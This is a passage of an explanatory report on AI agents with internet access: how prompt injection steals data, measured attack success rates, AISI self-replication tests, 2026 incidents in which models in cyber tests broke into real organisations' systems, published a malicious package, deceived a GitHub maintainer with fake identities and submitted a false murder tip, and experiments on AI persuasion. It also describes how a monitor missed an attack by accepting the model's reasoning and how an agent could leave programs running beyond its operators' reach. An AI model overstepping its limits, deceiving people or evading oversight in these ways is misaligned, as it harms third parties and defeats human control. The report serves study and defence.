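According to Willison, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

Suppose Maya is planning a surprise party and asks an agent to find a cake recipe. The agent can read her calendar, open web pages and send email. One recipe page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to email the page's author the date of the reader's next party. The agent treats this instruction as part of its job, finds the date in Maya's calendar and sends it. Maya gets her recipe and doesn't know that a stranger has learned about the party.

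Removing any one condition would have kept the date private. Without access to the calendar, the agent would have had no date to send. If it had searched only Maya's own cookbook, it would not have read the hidden line. If it had been unable to send anything out, it might still have looked up the date, but only Maya would have seen it.

Many ordinary products meet all three conditions. An email assistant does so by itself, because it can read private messages, receive messages from anyone and send replies. Willison also describes a GitHub tool that could read public reports from strangers, access private projects and publish changes. Users who connect tools from several suppliers can create the combination by accident, and no single supplier can prevent it.

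The three conditions apply only to data theft. An agent without access to private data could still follow a hidden instruction to post spam, and an agent that can't send anything out could still delete its user's files.

### How often the attacks work

Gray Swan, a security company, tests models with collections of injection attacks, and AI developers publish the results. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded within the stated number of attempts. The figures for Anthropic's Claude models come from The Decoder's articles *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for OpenAI's models come from the Astra system card.

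| Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025, older test) | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 15 | 8.5% |

Each company's newer model did much better than its predecessor. Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable because the companies may have used different sets of attacks and different safeguards.

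The results for Opus 4.5 show why a single attempt is a poor measure. An attacker who fails once can reword the hidden text and try again, and the measured success rate over 100 attempts was 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, that rate would have been about 99% (1 − 0.953^100). Some cases must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and more attempts helped less with those.

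The type of access makes a large difference too. The news site VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%. OpenAI found a similar pattern in GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks in the chat rarely worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

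In the best recent tests, attacks almost never succeeded. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code, and all 720 attempts on its latest models, across 72 scenarios, failed. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is more like 72 independent trials than 720, and the true success rate for similar scenarios could be as high as about 4% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that the safeguards could recognise a harmful instruction disguised as a routine step in setting up software.

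Even a very low success rate for injections may be too high, because an attacker can use one web page to target every agent that reads it. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections in outside content. At the remaining rate of 0.21%, a planted page read by 100,000 agents would fool about 210 of them. For this reason, Willison argues that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security, where attackers look for whatever still works.

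There is also less evidence about other companies' models. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat listed published injection tests from Anthropic for four kinds of tool, from OpenAI for one and from Google for none. OpenAI has since published more, but users can infer little about the many other agents online from good results for one company's newest model.

### Whether a model could keep copies of itself running

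Internet access might eventually allow an AI system to copy itself and keep running without its operators' consent, which researchers call self-replication. The system would need a copy of its own weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model), money, rented computers and a way to keep the copies running.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of these steps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computers, but they struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and to keep their access.

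AISI judged that models trying to replicate themselves were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions." A real attempt would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing, whereas the tests covered the steps separately and used simulated services where possible. AISI therefore concludes that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but that a model that passes them all might still fail in practice.

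A system with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). The chance for the 2025 models would be lower because they were weaker at the later stages. However, a system that failed without being noticed could try again.

These results cover models released up to October 2025. AISI has since reported that the length of cyber-security tasks that models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that recent models have exceeded its earlier trend. Newer models would therefore probably score higher on the replication tasks, but success in simplified tests would not show whether they could replicate on the real internet. At the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. Agents have since taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which a model can do without copying itself.

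An agent could also evade its operators more simply, by renting a computer and leaving an ordinary program there, such as one that sends a misleading email every morning. If the operators switched off the agent, the program would keep running until someone found it or the rental company stopped it. Such a program needs much less computing power than a copy of a large model, and the agent doesn't need access to its own weights to set it up.

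### What people gain from the connection

A model learns most of what it knows during training, so without outside sources it cannot know about a road that closed this morning or a medicine that a manufacturer recalled last week. Reading the web fills this gap and lets the model check an answer before giving it. Removing access can also cause errors. When OpenAI gave models questions that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable, some answers did not mention that the model could not search. At the highest reasoning setting, this happened ten times as often with GPT-5.6 Sol as with Astra. A user reading such an answer could mistake an old fact for a current one.

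Much other work is impossible offline. OpenAI says that Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install and test software. It also reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. An agent with that score would still often fail, but one that can do most of such a job could save an office a lot of time.

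The benefits don't all require the same access. An agent that looks up train times or summarizes today's news has to read web pages, but it doesn't need the user's inbox or bank account, so the user gets most of the benefit with little of the risk. The choice is harder for an assistant that handles email, because it has to read private messages and text from strangers, and be able to reply. An assistant that can only draft replies is safer, but its user still has to read and send each one.

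## What AI agents did on the live internet in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies' systems, published malicious software and tried to deceive strangers on the live internet, meaning real websites and services rather than copies or simulations. The people running the agents had not authorised any of this. Most known cases happened during tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn what someone could do by misusing it.

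In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of this kind, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. To measure the model's full ability, testers often switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in public versions. They rely on the sandbox, a closed computing environment, to keep the attack away from real targets.

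### Anthropic's review of its tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents and published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs, or separate attempts at a test, in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

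All six runs took place in environments belonging to Irregular, a testing partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they didn't specify which systems it could attack. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments did have internet access. The three models used in the runs responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

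In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, the model failed to find the user's name on its intended target, came across the real company's website and attacked it. It recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted an account. Anthropic gave these details in September. In July, it had mentioned stolen login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

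The case that concerns Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. While attacking a fictional company, the model found instructions for the company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an account to do this, and an email address to open the account. Email providers required a phone number, so it tried to get money for one, including by looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a provider it could use for free.

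The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and in that time 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in closed environments to check them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. The model had no information about the company when it published the package.

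Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

The remaining case from July involved an unreleased research model. During the task, the environment automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the missing target and ran several checks on whether the internet it had found was real. It wrongly concluded that it was using a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets, broke into systems that it took for other competitors' targets, and downloaded files. Later it recognised the name of a real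 company, decided it was outside the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic found a fourth case in August, in records that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command for ending it failed because of another configuration error. The model tried seven more times during the run. It also found a machine belonging to an outside party, took control of it with a password stored there, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. This case brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records automatically, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

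### A test with deliberate internet access

Anthropic had not meant these models to reach the internet. The UK's AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a cyber-security test, and its agents took unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave them this access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

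AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub, where maintainers decide whether to accept proposed changes. The agent researched the maintainers, submitted the code and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

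The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. In another part of the test, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those instructions, so the 10 runs were not fully independent.

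AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and only an attentive person prevented it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that the people were real.

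On 4 August, the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had made further attempts to break into other people's systems, according to Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review involved far more agents. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber-security test, and reached its production infrastructure, the systems that run its service. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

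METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

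The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the intrusion. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

### The false murder tip

The cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October arose from much more ordinary work. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

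Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. The web page for a harmless search form looks much like the one for a murder tip line, so the operator of an agent that picks its own tasks needs to know what each form is for.

The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

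Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes two other cases from the same disclosure. In one, Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times during the evaluation, the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, and the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. In the other, Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph had been taken and tried to consult a local government's property map. The model had only a limited ability to click through the site, so it retrieved the map data directly from the server.

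Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some happened in internal use rather than tests, and Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) says OpenAI had made a similar disclosure in September, with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.

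### The main cases compared

| Case | Did the testers intend internet access? | Safeguards | Known harm | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | No | Cyber filters off | Copied user data and deleted an account | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | No | Cyber filters off | Code ran on 15 systems; model entered a security company's database | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic traced it in July |
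| Research model attacks outside systems | No | Cyber filters off | Broke into systems and downloaded files | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | No | Cyber filters off | Took control of a machine and read private information | Anthropic, in August, about seven months later |
| AISI's test | Yes | Cyber filters off | None found | AISI's security monitoring, during the test |
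| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No | Unclear | Reached production systems | Hugging Face disclosed it; OpenAI traced it four days later |
| Haiku 4.5 submits a murder tip | Yes | Instructions that didn't mention forms | False report, stopped by a spam filter | Anthropic, about ten weeks later |

The affected organisations often did not know anything had happened. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations in its first review, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them. An expert Reuters interviewed suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed, according to Mint. The known cases come mainly from organisations that searched their records and published what they found, so the cases are weak evidence of which company's models behave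 worst.

### Operational error

People disagree about whether the testers or the models were at fault. In July, Anthropic judged its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. It argued that Claude had good reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones, because the instructions had ruled out internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also blames the misconfiguration, not a model deciding to break out.

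The errors mattered, but they don't explain everything the agents did. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. But some agents also broke the limits when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. And because AISI had opened the connection on purpose, a network error can't explain why an agent used it to deceive a maintainer.

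Anthropic changed its view after testing what would have made the models stop. Its researchers took the record of a run up to a chosen point, edited the evidence in it and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, signs of a real internet should have stopped it. When the researchers added such signs just before it committed to the malicious package, it said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. Yet it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them. A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

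Mythos 5 also interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. The researchers showed separate copies of the model one result from the run at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic therefore regrets making such strong claims in July about what its models believed.

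Operational error explains Opus 4.7's behaviour better. The model had already identified the company as real, so further proof made little difference. It acted against the company in 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with a domain record showing an established business. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were limited to reading information. A direct instruction to stay away reduced the rate to zero. One clear sentence in the original instructions about permitted targets might have prevented the attack.

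### Training that rewards finishing the task

Another explanation is that training taught the models to finish tasks even when that meant harming someone. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a task has a flaw, the model may earn a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. It could then learn to treat other restrictions as obstacles.

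Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model tried to leave its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. Anthropic later tested a version of this model in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario, with attacks made easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. This version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models, including Mythos 5, never attacked.

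The experiment shows that cheating in training can make a model willing to attack, but it does not show that such cheating caused the incidents of 2026. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its slanted reasoning and found no definite cause. Mild versions of this reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of its training attempts and did not become more common during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them. In about 0.025% of the attempts, the model said that it was in a simulation while accepting reckless, dishonest or destructive actions. These attempts were concentrated in computer tasks where flaws sometimes made the intended solution unavailable. This more closely resembles several of the live incidents, in which the model had lost its target or failed to find the flag.

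Long runs may make the problem worse. The seven runs at Anthropic each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the named systems were part of the exercise, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When they gave the same reminder three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. An instruction at the start of a day-long task might therefore have little effect by the end.

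AISI also thinks its agent deceived people as a by-product of pursuing the challenge. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior," after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way nobody wanted.

Yet the models would sometimes stop if they could. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an approved way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model abandoned the task in every replay that began soon after its target went down. It quit in 40% of the replays that began later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real. Testers could therefore reduce the risk by giving each task a permitted solution and letting the agent stop if it can't find one.

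### Goals of their own

Some of the agents' behavior resembles what people fear from a system with secret aims. AISI's agent disguised its earlier activity, and OpenAI's agents coordinated with one another through an unapproved channel. Both behaviors would help a system that was trying to escape human control.

In its own four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between agents. The same model did try to conceal its activity in AISI's test, but it did so to get its code accepted and solve the challenge. METR's account also connects the Hugging Face attack to the test the agents were taking, since they seemed to be looking for information about the scoring program. None of these findings suggests that the agents used their access to pursue an unrelated plan.

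The evidence can't rule out hidden goals, because some of it comes from the models' own reasoning and answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described a question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools produced text suggesting that the surroundings were real. But these tools can produce made-up text, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

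The research model's willingness to quit is more informative because it is an action rather than a statement. If the model had wanted internet access for a purpose of its own, it would have had reason to keep working. This evidence doesn't extend to Mythos 5, whose behaviour was worse. For now, the best-supported explanation is that testers' mistakes or choices gave the agents access, and that the models tended to keep pursuing a task when they should have stopped. How they acquired that tendency is much less certain.

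### How far the incidents apply to public products

Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500 (6 of 141,006). AISI's figure was about one in 12. Neither figure measures how likely an agent in everyday use is to attack a stranger. Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. AISI used hard challenges, and some of its agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

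To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took such actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this exercise.

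Public products have protections that these tests lacked. Anthropic checked the first three incidents against the cyber filters in its released models, and the filters would have blocked all three almost immediately. Claude Code's automatic mode, which reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked unusually like a normal exercise.

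A separate monitor, which examines Anthropic's records after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Cyber filters would also do little about the Philadelphia case, because Haiku 4.5 filled in a public form rather than breaking into anything. Anyone with a browser can fill in that form, and Haiku's instructions allowed it to submit forms.

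## How well AI systems persuade people

The agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's test failed because the maintainer refused. When a digital-only system needs human help, its success depends on how often people agree to give it. Researchers have measured this in controlled experiments, but mostly with much smaller requests.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

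*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does. It defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. A doctor who shows a patient good evidence for a drug is persuading her. If he plays on her fear of dying so that she won't ask about side effects, he is manipulating her. If he invents a clinical trial, he is also deceiving her.

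The DeepMind study measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from whether it changed people's minds or behaviour. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India either discussed public policy, finance or health with the model, Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards. The model changed some people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Counting these tactics in a transcript is therefore a poor way to judge how much influence a model had. Most other experiments measure only whether people changed, so their results combine the effects of honest argument and manipulation.

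### How an experiment measures persuasion

Suppose 1,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "the state should own the railways" from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, chat with an AI system instructed to argue for the statement. The other half, the control group, chat with an AI system about cooking. Everyone then rates the statement again.

effect = change in the persuasion group − change in the control group

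If the average rises from 45 to 57 in the persuasion group and from 45 to 47 in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points (12 − 2). The control group shows how much people's answers change when nobody tries to persuade them. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in age or political interest is unlikely to explain the result. Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression that also adjusts for each person's first answer.

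An average effect of 10 points might mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a fifth of the group moved 50 points and nobody else moved. An immediate second rating can't show whether the change lasts, so some researchers contact the same people again weeks or months later.

### Contests with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. In three experiments, they discussed one of 10 British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and the researchers told them to argue by providing information.

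The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The table shows, in percentage points, each human group's effect compared with a neutral chat and the AI systems' lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
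| 132 random online workers | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead; £140 an hour and prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; about eight hours of paid research; prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

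To help the humans catch up, the researchers then coached 43 returning debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

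The fourth experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for this charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had a neutral chat, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. Claude got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

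### Why the AI systems won

An elite debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an AI system produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' speed and limited it to messages of about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation does not prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because long, fast messages may also persuade in other ways, such as by leaving the reader less time to think of objections.

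Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their chat partner had lied. People's own sense of whether a chat partner is honest therefore gives them little protection against false claims.

The contest suited the AI systems in some ways. It took place entirely in text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a doctor writing to a patient she has treated for years might do better than any chatbot. The experiments did not include experienced salespeople or negotiators.

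### What makes a model more persuasive

Earlier experiments measured how much a developer or user can increase a model's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. They estimated the following effects, again in percentage points.

| Change | Added persuasion |
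|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, possibly chance |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

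The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. This difference had a larger effect than the 3.19-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added much less to the largest AI companies' own models, about 0.6 points on average. Many small open models can run on a laptop, so safeguards at those companies cannot prevent other people from building a persuasive chatbot.

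Telling a model to use facts worked better than telling it to use techniques from psychology and political campaigning. Some of those techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points and 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

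These errors were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to make a persuasive model more accurate without making it less persuasive.

### Whether knowing the listener helps

Many people fear that AI systems will exploit personal data to find the argument that works best on each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), seemed to support this fear. In the study, 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, their opponent knew their age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

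When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81% higher odds of agreeing more strongly with their opponent than in debates between two people without it. Excluding ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human opponent. The information did not measurably help human opponents.

These results suggest that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, but the direct test is to compare GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 49% (95% confidence interval −3% to +128%), so the data may have helped a lot or not at all.

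The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were far larger, so they estimate the effect of using personal data much more precisely. None of the three methods tested, including one that used participants' own explanations of their opinions, added more than one point. Together, the two studies suggest that basic facts about a listener help a little on average. Salvi's debates are consistent with a larger benefit in some settings but do not demonstrate one.

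Neither study gave a model years of private messages or details of a listener's debts. Such information might matter more for choosing whom to approach than for improving the argument. Someone who wants a bank employee to leak a file would benefit from knowing which employee needs money, even if the wording of the request stayed the same.

### Persuaders with money at stake

In political experiments, people lose nothing by changing their answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. They could chat with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money when the participant chose a particular answer, which was right for some questions and wrong for others. Participants knew that the persuader might be an AI system and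 that the persuader's advice might not help them.

People who took the quiz alone answered 70% of the questions correctly. Human persuaders who were told to argue for the wrong answer lowered accuracy to 62%, and Claude lowered it to 55%. When told to argue for the right answer, humans raised accuracy to 78% and Claude raised it to 82%.

AI systems were not always more persuasive than humans. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, quiz takers followed the model's advice about as often as they had followed human advice, although it was better than the humans at misleading them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found conflicting results in earlier research and attributed much of the variation to differences in context. Those comparisons involved older models, so the contests with debaters and canvassers are better evidence about recent ones.

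### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their contests again. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation on how much they gave.

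In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The two follow-ups used different models, so their results can't be combined to show how quickly the effect fades, but both suggest that one conversation loses most of its influence within months.

The fading of persuasion matters a great deal in an election campaign, where a voter may have months to change her mind back, but much less when the persuader needs only one action. For example, a technician who gives out a password during a conversation can't take it back when he has doubts a month later.

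Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or weaken it. In the quiz experiment, Claude initially led human persuaders by about 13 points, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each question. The drop came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers confidently rejected one such argument, they followed Claude 60% of the time, down from 73%. They did not become similarly wary of human persuaders.

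### From an opinion to a dangerous request

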